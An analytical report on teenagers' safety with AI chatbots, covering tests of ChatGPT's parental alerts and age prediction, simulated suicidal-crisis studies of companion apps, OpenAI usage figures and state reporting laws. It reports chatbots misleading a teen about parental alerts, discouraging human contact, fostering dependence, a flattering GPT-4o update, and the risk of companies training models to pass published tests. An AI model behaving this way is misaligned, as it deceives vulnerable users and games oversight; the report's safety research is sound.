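Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when OpenAI's systems detect a high-risk conversation. To find out what triggers these alerts, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers posed as four teenagers, aged 13 to 17, and explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in every conversation. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. None of the parents' accounts received an alert.

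Parents did receive alerts for two accounts that testers used for the main crisis tests. Before the launch, one account sent 990 prompts over several weeks. The psychiatrists had judged that 541 of these warranted a crisis resource. The linked parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and one three days after. After the launch, another account sent 450 prompts, including 251 that warranted a resource. Its linked parent also received two alerts, each within an hour of the testing on that subject. These alerts did not include the time of the conversation, and the parent received no more as the testers continued. The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history, not on how serious any one message is.

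OpenAI offered another explanation in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), saying that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls became active. It told the institute that parents start to receive alerts only about three hours after accounts are linked. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, replied that several of the accounts had been linked for longer than that and testers still received nothing, according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). The institute confirmed that other accounts had been linked for less than three hours, but did not say how many accounts were in either group.

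The accounts linked for less than three hours provide almost no evidence of what triggers an alert. The rest are reasonable evidence that a parent can't rely on getting one, but there may be only a handful of them. They also don't prove that message history is the trigger, because the accounts that produced alerts had weeks of crisis messages and had presumably been linked for weeks too. A better experiment would link 40 accounts, have half discuss homework and half discuss a crisis for a week, then send the same explicit message from every account. If history matters, alerts should come mostly from the accounts that discussed a crisis.

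Even if OpenAI is right, the delay matters because a worried parent might link the accounts on the same evening a child seems to be in trouble. OpenAI added the three-hour wait to its help page only after the institute's tests, so before then a parent would have had no reason to think the alerts were not yet working. In one test, ChatGPT also assured a 16-year-old persona that it wouldn't contact her parents, although alerts were on. By contrast, some mental health apps the institute tested phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

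Philanthropists and the technology industry fund the institute, and ABC News reports that OpenAI is among Common Sense Media's funders. This could have made the testers lenient, but they gave ChatGPT their worst rating. As an advocacy group, Common Sense Media also has a reason to publicise alarming results. The institute's published counts are more persuasive than its overall rating, which depends partly on its own judgement of how much each harm matters.

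### Thirteen-year-olds on adult accounts

OpenAI uses age prediction to identify minors who register as adults, drawing on signals such as the subjects a user discusses and the times of day they use ChatGPT. To test this, the institute registered several accounts with an age of 19, then had testers write as young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent roughly 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats about locker combinations, puberty, middle-school homework and needing lifts from parents. Some said they were 13. None of the accounts switched to the teen mode.

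OpenAI told Axios that it looks for several signals rather than relying only on a stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. It said users get some extra content protections in the meantime, though weaker than those in the teen mode. The test ended after one week, so OpenAI might have identified these users later. The test does show that a 13-year-old could go at least a week without the full protections, and testers saw no sign of the interim ones.

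In some replies, ChatGPT correctly stated that the user was 13. Waiting for more evidence before changing an account is defensible, since adults mention being 13 in jokes and stories. But it would be hard to justify waiting two weeks before treating a suicidal message as a child's. It would make sense for an incident report to record both the registered age and any age the user gave in the conversation. Otherwise, the regulator would receive a report listing this user as 19.

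### Companion apps in a simulated crisis

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares companion apps with general assistants. Researchers from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research group FAR.AI had a language model play six people in a suicidal crisis, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. The simulated users had 20-turn conversations with the public versions of Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general assistants. The user had suicidal thoughts in half of the conversations and a suicide plan in the other half. The researchers ran each combination ten times, 960 conversations in total, and used GPT-5.4 to flag harmful behaviour such as deflecting, glorifying suicide or discouraging human contact.

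The companion apps averaged 15.1 flags per conversation and the general assistants averaged 5.0. Grok 4.3 accounted for most of the assistants' flags, with an average of 12.0, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5. Without Grok, the assistants' average would have been about 2.7. A law that covered only companion apps would not have applied to Grok, even though it averaged almost as many flags as those apps.

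Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour and mostly agreed with them, but that doesn't show that GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. The large gap between products is therefore more trustworthy than the exact number of flags. The averages cover all six personas, four of whom are adults. Character.AI had stopped offering minors open-ended chat before the researchers collected their data, so its results for the two teenage personas presumably apply to children who had registered as adults.

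Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* found that AI mental health apps were often no safer than ChatGPT or Gemini, and rated Wysa, a popular AI therapy app, an unacceptable risk. Apps that involved licensed professionals did better. They can also refer a suicidal teenager to someone, whereas most companion apps can only display a phone number.

### How much depends on the persona

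A teenage persona who politely accepts advice may get safer replies from a chatbot than one who argues. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *SAFE-Teen*. With help from twelve clinicians, they developed 106 scenarios involving teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a language model played the teenager. When the chatbot offered help or set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager, such as agreeing or refusing to tell a parent. The copies were identical up to that point, so a consistent difference afterwards must come from the teenager's response.

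The researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots and scored them against 22 safety criteria. When the teenage persona pushed back against a limit, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, with increases in more than 80 per cent of the chatbots. When the persona declined outside help, more than 90 per cent of the chatbots did worse on emotional dependence. A company that tested only with cooperative personas would therefore underestimate its chatbot's failures with teenagers who resist help.

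Mock and colleagues also tested the chatbots after giving them the user's age and instructing them to prioritise safety and reduce emotional dependence. The overall failure rate fell from 43.3 to 24.9 per cent. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 per cent, but the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52 per cent of the time.

Recognising a veiled reference to suicide is a hard technical problem that a sentence of instructions doesn't solve. Getting a chatbot to encourage dependence less appears much easier, at least if nobody has trained the model to maximise engagement. An operator that let its chatbot keep encouraging dependence would therefore find it hard to argue that the technology made this unavoidable.

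These conversations ran through developers' connections to the models, so they bypassed the filters and parental alerts in the finished apps. Testing the model alone helps explain a failure, but testing the app, as Common Sense Media did, better shows what a child would see. It is also uncertain how realistic the simulated teenagers were. Clinicians rated the chosen simulator "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments, but they are adults judging how teenagers write.

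Tests with simulated teenagers cannot give a failure rate for real users, because the researchers choose the mix of messages and only the operator knows the real one. After the launch, ChatGPT named a hotline in 77 per cent of replies about suicide and self-harm and 3 per cent of replies about depression. The combined rate would be 40 per cent if real teenagers sent equal numbers of both kinds of message, and about 70 per cent if nine in ten messages concerned suicide or self-harm.

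The tests are also too short to capture a relationship that develops over months. A researcher can find out in an afternoon whether a character will flirt with a user who says she is 13, but not whether it would gradually turn her against her friends. The method does work very well for detecting omissions, such as failing to refer a suicidal user to help, because the researcher knows when a referral is due and can send the same message again after every software update.

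Publishing the exact prompts would let others repeat a test, but it would also let a company train its chatbot to pass. A regulator could avoid this by keeping some prompts secret and replacing them regularly. Safety testers also face considerable legal uncertainty because of platforms' terms of service, according to Torney's (2025) written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*. A law could remove that uncertainty by protecting independent researchers who open test accounts in the names of invented children.

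## Usage figures and surveys of teenagers

OpenAI has published some figures on how long real teenagers chat and how many are in distress, which tests with invented teenagers can't show. Its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT came out on 7 October 2026, the same day Common Sense Media rated the product an unacceptable risk for minors.

Teenagers spent an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2 per cent chatted for over three hours without stopping, according to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters article in Geo News. Teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared.

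### Averages and heavy users

Average use can be low even when a few teenagers are very heavy users. For example, if 94 out of 100 teenagers used ChatGPT for five minutes a day, four for two hours and two for four hours, the average would be 14.3 minutes, and the six heaviest users would account for two-thirds of the total time.

The 2 per cent figure gives some idea of how large this group is, but three hours without stopping is an extreme threshold. It excludes a 15-year-old who chats for two and a half hours every night. In a Pew Research Center survey covered in Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots*, 59 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they used ChatGPT. About 21 million people in the United States are that age, so even 2 per cent of the ChatGPT users among them would be nearly 250,000 teenagers. If 2 per cent is the share on a typical day, the share who chat that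 long at least once a month could be much higher.

Measurements from outside OpenAI show that an average can be misleading. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) summarises a study of 6,488 American children aged 4 to 17, about a third of whom used generative AI apps on their devices. These users averaged 2.37 minutes a day, but the median was 11 seconds, and a small subset used the apps for more than 40 minutes a day. The median and the time spent by the heaviest 1 per cent of users would therefore be more useful than the average OpenAI published.

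OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* describes users whose accounts the company has identified as belonging to minors, the only minors it can report on. This leaves out users like the Common Sense Media testers who registered as 19-year-olds but wrote as 13-year-olds.

OpenAI's figures may also overstate how much of teenagers' use is schoolwork and understate the conversations that most worry parents. The company predicts age partly from what people discuss and when, so it probably identifies a teenager who asks about algebra in the afternoon more easily than one who role-plays a romance late at night.

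OpenAI can't see what its users do on other companies' apps. A girl might spend ten minutes on homework with ChatGPT and then three hours with a companion character on another app. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an advocacy group's case for a duty of care, suggests that teenagers may move towards chatbots with fewer safeguards. In the study of children's devices, seven of the 17 apps with at least ten users were companionship apps, though ChatGPT was far more widely used than any of them, reaching 79 per cent of the children who used AI.

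### Break reminders without a comparison group

OpenAI reported that 48 per cent of conversations paused or ended within five minutes of a break reminder, and offered this as a sign that its efforts to moderate teenagers' use were working. But some of those conversations would have ended anyway, and the figure does not show how many. Suppose reminders appear in 1,000 conversations and 480 of them pause or end within five minutes. The reminders made a difference in only 30 conversations if 450 would have stopped in that time without one, and in 380 if 100 would have.

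Effect of the reminder = share who stop within five minutes of a reminder − share who would have stopped in the same five minutes without one

OpenAI's figure is only the first of these two shares. The second could easily be almost as large, because the reminders go to teenagers who have already spent an extended time on ChatGPT, as OpenAI explained in July 2026. If chats that reach this point last another eight minutes on average and are equally likely to end at any moment, about 46 per cent would end within five minutes without a reminder.

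A count of ended conversations would also record a success when a boy closes one chat and immediately opens another, even though he hasn't put the phone away. If the reminders are as rare as they were in Common Sense Media's tests, "nearly half" could also be half of a small number.

OpenAI could test whether the reminders work by withholding them from a random half of eligible teenagers for a few weeks and recording when each one would have appeared. It could then compare how long the two groups spent on ChatGPT, across all their chats, for the rest of the evening after that point. Nobody yet knows whether this safety feature does anything, which is a reason to run the test even though withholding it from children may seem objectionable.

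OpenAI's claim that users with access to the teen mode sent more education-related messages has a similar weakness. The company launched the mode on 18 August, around the start of the American school year, so a comparison with July would have shown an increase even if the mode had no effect. OpenAI introduced the features gradually, and comparing teenagers who already had them with those still waiting would be much fairer, especially if the company had chosen the first group at random.

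In July, OpenAI said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turned to ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. More use for schoolwork wouldn't necessarily mean less use for companionship, because a teenager who asks a single homework question counts in that group, whatever else she talks about that week.

### Users who write about suicide

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", according to MLex's *OpenAI estimates 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent* (2025). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week, the figure reported in ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent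 of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The suicide estimate comes from what people wrote. It therefore leaves out anyone who hinted at suicide without mentioning it directly, and it may include people who were writing fiction. OpenAI said that such rare conversations are difficult to measure accurately, according to Storyboard18's *Over a million ChatGPT users discuss suicide weekly, says OpenAI* (2025). With hundreds of millions of users, a company has to rely largely on software to find them, and even a small error rate matters a great deal:

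Share flagged = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Recall is the share of true cases that the detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If 0.10 per cent of users are planning suicide, a detector with 80 per cent recall and a 0.07 per cent false-positive rate will flag 0.15 per cent of users, and nearly half of those flags will be false alarms. A detector with 50 per cent recall and no false positives will flag the same share if 0.30 per cent of users are planning suicide. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, for instance by having clinicians check a sample, but an outsider can't tell from the percentage how reliable it is.

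The estimate covers users of all ages, and the Reuters article on the teen report gives no equivalent for minors. Teenagers may write about suicide more often than adults, or less often if they mostly ask about homework. ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion users, so the 2025 rate would mean about 1.8 million people a week, but both the rate and the mix of users may have changed. A yearly total can't be calculated from the weekly figure without knowing how many people write about suicide in more than one week. It would be 1.2 million if the same 1.2 million people did so every week, and over 60 million if they were different people each week.

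None of this shows that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are thinking about suicide, and some of them will tell a chatbot. The estimate is much better evidence that many people need a good reply when they do.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and found that it behaved as intended 91 per cent of the time, according to the British station V2 Radio. Multiplying the remaining 9 per cent by 1.2 million would not give a reliable count of the suicidal people who get bad replies from ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had picked hard cases, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations may be much lower. Some people may also have several such conversations in a week, which gives them more chances of getting a bad reply. To estimate that number, OpenAI would have to score a random sample of real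 conversations.

### How many teenagers use chatbots

Surveys can cover all chatbots, including those whose makers publish no usage figures. Pew surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025, and weighted the answers to represent teenagers who live with their parents, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Sixty-four per cent used chatbots, about three in ten used them daily, and 16 per cent used them several times a day or almost constantly. ChatGPT was the most popular, followed by Gemini (23 per cent) and Meta AI (20 per cent). Scientific American reported that Black and Hispanic teenagers were slightly more likely than white teenagers to use chatbots every day.

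Common Sense Media's 2026 census covered children aged 9 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that 67 per cent of them had used AI chatbots and 40 per cent mentioned ChatGPT. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the census's broader finding that 86 per cent use or interact with AI, "24 percent of them daily". The broader figure presumably includes AI that children encounter without seeking it, such as summaries in search results. If the 24 per cent is a share of the 86 per cent, about 21 per cent of all the children use AI daily. That is lower than Pew's three in ten, as expected from a survey that included nine-year-olds.

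The two surveys' figures for ChatGPT are also fairly consistent. If 59 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds and 40 per cent of all 9- to 17-year-olds use it, then roughly one in six children aged 9 to 12 does, assuming equal numbers of children at each age and that mentioning ChatGPT means using it. These children are too young for OpenAI's teen mode, so they either don't appear in the company's teen figures or appear under a false age.

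Common Sense Media's 2025 survey found that nearly three in four teenagers had tried an AI companion, yet in Pew's survey that autumn, only 64 per cent said they used any chatbot. Every companion is a chatbot, so the two surveys must have measured different things. Some teenagers had probably tried a companion once and never gone back. Others may have counted ChatGPT as a companion because they had asked it for advice about a friend.

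The difference between the 2025 and 2026 results does not measure a trend, because the census included younger children and having used a chatbot is different from having tried a companion. A survey could track companionship better by asking the same age group the same question every year, preferably a specific one, such as whether they had talked to a chatbot as a friend or partner in the past week.

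### Heavy use and dependence

Pew's 16 per cent measures how often teenagers use chatbots, not whether they depend on them. A pupil who asks five short chemistry questions over a day counts as a more frequent user than a boy who talks to one character from midnight to three. In the study of children's devices, one in eight participants used AI apps at night. That figure is closer to what worries parents, but it would include a child who asked a single question at bedtime. To measure dependence, researchers would have to ask teenagers whether they had tried and failed to cut down, lost sleep, or given up time with friends.

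OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that roughly 0.15 per cent of users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, about the same share as showed signs of suicidal planning. Kirk and colleagues saw an early sign of dependence in about 23 per cent of the adults in their trial. The two measures are very different, and the gap between them suggests that reported rates depend heavily on where a company sets the threshold.

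Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) presents a survey of teenagers in several countries. Learning and research were still the main uses, but a growing share of young people, particularly in Brazil, turned to AI for personal advice and social connection. These patterns varied considerably by country, gender and how heavily teenagers used the tools. The survey put ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and Character.AI in one category, so its overall figures combine a role-play app with one that many teenagers use for essays.

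Even if heavy users were lonelier, a survey of this kind couldn't show that chatbots had made them so. Following the same teenagers for a year, as Folk and Dunn did with adults, would show whether loneliness or chatbot use tended to come first. But something else, such as being bullied, could still cause both.

### Figures that only the operator can produce

Other pollsters can repeat Pew's survey, and researchers who monitor children's devices can roughly check how long teenagers spend on an app. But only OpenAI has the conversations and their timestamps, so nobody else can check how many teenagers chat for three hours without stopping, what they do after a break reminder, or how many users write about suicide.

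Surveys are a poor way to measure rare behaviour. If 0.15 per cent of teenagers wrote to a chatbot about planning suicide in a given week, Pew's sample of 1,458 would include about two of them, and they might not admit it. Researchers could ask volunteers to donate their chat histories, but the teenagers with the most worrying conversations would probably be the least willing to share them.

OpenAI also decides which of its figures to publish. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram to settle claims that it had designed them to addict children. Seven weeks later, OpenAI had an interest in showing that its own teenage users were not addicted. It probably did not invent the numbers, because a false public statement could be used against it in court. But it could truthfully publish a reassuring average and withhold the figures for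 its heaviest users.

An outside auditor could check the suicide estimate without making anyone's chats public. Clinicians would read a sample of the conversations that the company's software had flagged, to find false alarms, and a much larger random sample of the rest, to find missed cases. If the true share were 0.15 per cent and the software caught 80 per cent of cases, the clinicians would have to check about 3,300 unflagged users to find one missed case.

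## What existing laws require companies to report

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 243 will require every operator of a companion-chatbot platform to submit an annual report. Oregon, Washington and Georgia passed similar requirements after California did. OpenAI can currently choose which figures about suicidal users it publishes, and SB 243 will remove part of that choice.

### California's annual report

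New York's AI companion law was the first in any state to take effect, in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Only California's law requires companies to report anything.

California law bars an operator from letting its chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing suicidal or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of the protocol on its website. The act doesn't specify how much detail, so a company could probably comply with a few sentences that give parents little information.

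From July 2027, the operator must also report to the state Department of Public Health's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must include the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year, and describe its protocols for responding to suicidal users and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide with them. The office will post data from the reports on its website. Since operators must already publish details of their protocols, the number of referrals may be the only new information the public gets.

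The operator must leave out anything that identifies a user, which is sensible because a suicidal teenager's messages don't belong in a public report. The report is also limited to the listed items, so a company that wanted to disclose how many referrals it had missed would have to do so elsewhere.

The figures will also be old. A report sent on 1 July 2027 will cover 2026, so the office will wait 18 months to learn of a referral issued on 1 January. If a software update in February 2026 made a chatbot stop giving referrals, the year's total might be lower than expected, but the office would have no earlier year to compare it with.

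One clause requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", although nothing they must report under the enacted law calls for such a measurement. The clause would make more sense in an earlier version of the bill, which required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation.

It is also unclear who would enforce the reporting duty. SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A child who received no crisis referral might be able to show an injury, but a company's failure to file a report with a state office would rarely injure anyone. Adam's Law, California's second chatbot law, lets public prosecutors seek penalties of up to $15,000 per affected child, but only for violations of its own chapter, which doesn't contain the annual reporting duty. Prosecutors might still be able to enforce that duty under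 the state's general law against unlawful business practices.

### What legislators cut from SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) for the 4 September 2025 version of the bill describes roughly what became law. Its *Senate Third Reading* (2025) for the 3 July version describes a considerably stronger reporting duty.

| What the operator had to provide | 3 July | 4 September |
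|---|---|---|
| Number of times it detected suicidal ideation by users | Yes | No |
| Number of times a chatbot brought up suicidal ideation or actions | Yes | No |
| Number of crisis referrals | No | Yes |
| Its protocols, in the annual report | No | Yes |
| Regular independent audits, with a public summary | Yes | No |

Neither version required operators to report both detections and referrals. If an operator detected suicidal ideation 10,000 times in a year and issued 9,000 referrals, it would have reported the 10,000 detections under the July version and would report the 9,000 referrals under the enacted law. The office would need both numbers to see that 1,000 detected cases had apparently gone without a referral. Even then, it wouldn't learn about cases the company's software had missed.

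The number of times a chatbot brought up suicide would have been more direct evidence of failure, since it concerned what the chatbot did. But this measure was seriously flawed because it would also have counted a chatbot asking a despairing user whether he was thinking of killing himself, which a clinician might well ask. A company that wanted a low count could have trained its chatbot to avoid the subject. A better measure would have counted only messages that encouraged suicide or treated it as a reasonable choice.

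The opposition came from a coalition of trade groups: TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Civil Justice Association of California. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's July committee analysis, the coalition argued that annual reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models "without a significant risk reduction or benefit to users". It also objected to including such models in the bill, arguing that users were less likely to mistake them for people.

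The committee's staff defended both requirements. They pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems for detecting suicidal users, and thought it reasonable to assume that the companies tracked how often these systems flagged someone. They said audits might cost money, but that without them companies would be "grading their own homework".

The staff had the better argument about the counts. If the Raine family is right that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, the company already had software that could produce such a total. The coalition's complaint about cost is stronger for audits, which require outside experts and access to records and would burden a small company much more than Google.

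The bill's registered supporters included California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the California Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, Tech Oversight California and the Transparency Coalition. In its letter, the Transparency Coalition praised the limits on addictive design, the reminders that the chatbot wasn't human, and the suicide protocol. It didn't mention the counts or the audits, so the strongest recorded defence of them came from the committee's staff.

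The published analyses do not identify who asked for the cuts. The trade groups had opposed both the reports and the audits and got much of what they wanted, but that doesn't prove their letter caused the cuts. The state's costs are an unlikely explanation, because the Department of Public Health had said its existing staff could collect and publish the data. A shortage of votes is also an unlikely explanation, since the bill had passed the Senate 28 to 5 and cleared three Assembly committees with one vote against it in each. The bill's sponsors may have been more worried about the governor, who vetoed a stricter chatbot bill the same year.

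### What became of the risk assessments in Adam's Law

Audit provisions returned the following year in SB 1119, which became Adam's Law on 10 September 2026 (CalMatters, 2026). SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill built on the framework of a ballot measure on chatbots that Common Sense Media and OpenAI had jointly proposed. The two organisations had halted the measure after child-safety and civil-society groups criticised both its content and the decision to go around the Legislature.

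From July 2027, the law requires an operator to assess child-safety risks before it releases a new companion chatbot or substantially modifies an existing one. GovBuddy's summary describes these assessments as annual, but the enacted text on the same page does not require them every year.

Requiring a new assessment when a chatbot materially changes is in one respect better than requiring one on a fixed date. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 lasted only a few days, so an assessment the following January would have come too late to help the people who used it. But an operator may have to decide for itself whether an update "materially changes" a chatbot. The rule also doesn't cover changes in who uses the chatbot. If an unmodified chatbot suddenly became popular with 13-year-olds, the law would not require a new assessment, although the risks might be very different.

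The June 2026 version of the bill, described in the California Legislature's committee analysis, would have required operators to consider data from actual use and how risks differ by age. The final law requires a summary of the operator's evaluations, its methods, and the benchmarks and research it consulted, so an operator could base an assessment largely on tests run before release. The operator must document the assessment and the measures it took in response, but it doesn't have to send the assessment to anyone.

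The state will instead learn about a company's conduct from the audits. Within 30 business days of each audit, the operator must send the attorney general a summary that covers its safety measures, how it tested them, and any material deviations from the law. The attorney general can get the full report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential. The June version of the bill included broader provisions that were later removed. It would have required annual audits and sent every audit report to the attorney general, who would have published a yearly report on them and set up a way for researchers to use anonymised data.

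A trade coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the June version of the bill unless legislators amended what it called prescriptive and burdensome obligations. TechNet objected that the bill overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. Children Now and Encode supported the bill but wanted it strengthened, while the Children's Advocacy Institute, Parent Collective and Oakland Privacy would support it only if it was changed.

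Startups got substantial relief from the audit requirement because operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Companion apps' combined mobile revenue was running at only about $600 million a year in early 2026, so probably no dedicated companion app is large enough to need an audit before 2032. The early audits will mostly examine companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, leaving out the apps that did worst in the crises simulated by Liao, Lim and colleagues.

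The law's duty to preserve records covers more than deaths and serious self-harm. When an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line. If it notifies the parent, it must preserve the relevant chats in a form it can export, and it can't delete the child's account while it keeps those chats. The operator will then have assembled much of an incident report, but it doesn't have to send it to anyone. Sending the attorney general a one-page notice that the file exists would add very little work.

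In the first half of 2027, neither California law will apparently require break reminders or measures against sexually explicit images, even for users the company knows are minors. Adam's Law deletes these requirements from SB 243. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, when most new Californian laws do, but the replacement protections don't start until 1 July.

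### The states that followed

Sources give different numbers of states with chatbot laws because they count different things. In June 2026, Eichen and Leong counted 11. At about the same time, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gave a total of 12 but listed the same 11, with Hawaii's bill still awaiting the governor's signature. By 1 September, Hawaii's law was in force, and *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) listed 12 states.

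*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states in late August. The list included Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, three of the five states that had passed chatbot laws in 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). The tracker covers any law written specifically for chatbots, including mental-health chatbots. The best count is therefore 12 states with companion laws and 15 with chatbot laws of some kind. The laws that California and New York adopted in September and October did not change either total because both states were already counted.

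Only some of these laws require companies to report anything. The following table sets out the duties in Oregon, Washington, Georgia and California.

| Law | What the operator must report | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon SB 1546 | Number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year; details of its protocol | The public, on a website | In force 1 January 2027; report due by 31 December each year |
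| Washington HB 2225 | Number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year; details of its protocol | The public, on its website and app | In force 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia SB 540 | Number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year; plain-language summary of its protocol | The public, on its website and app | In force 1 July 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year; its protocols | Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data | 1 July 2027 |
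| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Summary of each child-safety audit | Attorney general, with a shorter version for the public | First audits due by 1 January 2029 for existing products |

Oregon originally planned to follow California by having companies report to a state agency, the Oregon Health Authority. An amendment recorded by the Oregon Legislative Assembly replaced this with a requirement to post on a public website. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* notes that Washington made the same change to California's model.

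When companies post their figures online, parents and journalists can see them without waiting for a government office. But no state official has to collect the figures, compare them or check whether any are missing. California's office will have all the reports in one place, but SB 243 gives it no express power to question a company about its figures, so the practical difference may be small.

The final text of the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires the first report by the end of 2027. The report must give the number of referrals made under the law during the preceding calendar year, 2026, when the law wasn't yet in force. If the text is read literally, the first report could show zero referrals, and the public might not see the figure for 2027 until the last day of 2028.

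Oregon's protocol requirements are better than its reporting rule. The operator must use clinical best practices to decide what the chatbot does when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did. The annual report doesn't have to show how often the chatbot took these further steps or whether they helped.

The four referral counts won't be strictly comparable. California's covers suicide and self-harm. Washington's protocol also covers eating disorders, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* also includes eating disorders and serious injury from threats of violence. If a chatbot issued 700 referrals for suicide and self-harm, 200 for eating disorders and 100 for threats, its operator might report 700 in California, 900 in Washington and 1,000 in Georgia.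 California, Oregon and Georgia also don't state whether the total covers only their own residents, so a company might report a national figure to each.

A product may count as a companion chatbot in some of the four states but not in others. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026) describes Washington's definition as broad, like California's, and Oregon's as narrower. Oregon and Georgia both follow New York in covering only systems that ask unprompted emotional questions, so OpenAI could owe a report on ChatGPT in California and Washington but not in Oregon or Georgia.

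Georgia has the clearest means of enforcing its reporting duty. Its attorney general can seek up to $10,000 for each knowing violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for each user affected. In Washington, both the attorney general and consumers can sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Oregon relies on lawsuits by individuals who have suffered a loss or injury, so its law has the same problem as SB 243.

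On 28 October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a bill on unsafe chatbot features that lawmakers had passed in June. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general will be able to sue developers for damages, have a chatbot shut down and have data destroyed (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Companies will have to verify users' ages and then delete the age data (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Neither article describes a duty to report violations, so the attorney general will presumably have to learn of them from complaints, tests or investigations.

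The remaining companion laws are in Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island. Tobey and colleagues list four subjects that the twelve states' laws have in common: disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, safeguards for minors, crisis protocols, and false claims to hold a professional licence. Reports of individual failures aren't on the list. Gluck and Fryc's tracker has a code for emergency reports to law enforcement, and none of the 16 enacted laws had that code in August. This is fairly good evidence that these states don't require such reports either, though a tracker can miss a clause that a full reading of the statute would find.

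Companies will have little time to prepare for some of these laws. Tobey and colleagues expected the laws in nine of the twelve states to take effect in 2027. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* gives an earlier date of 1 October 2026 for Connecticut.

### Duties outside the United States

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to a national authority, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or 10 days if somebody has died. Serious incidents include any that lead "directly or indirectly" to a death or to serious harm to a person's health.

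Companion chatbots mostly fall outside this duty because the act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, but not companionship. An app might qualify if it inferred emotions from a user's voice or face, which is a listed use, but inferring them from typed messages doesn't count. The EU moved to postpone most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, but the delay doesn't affect a typical companion app.

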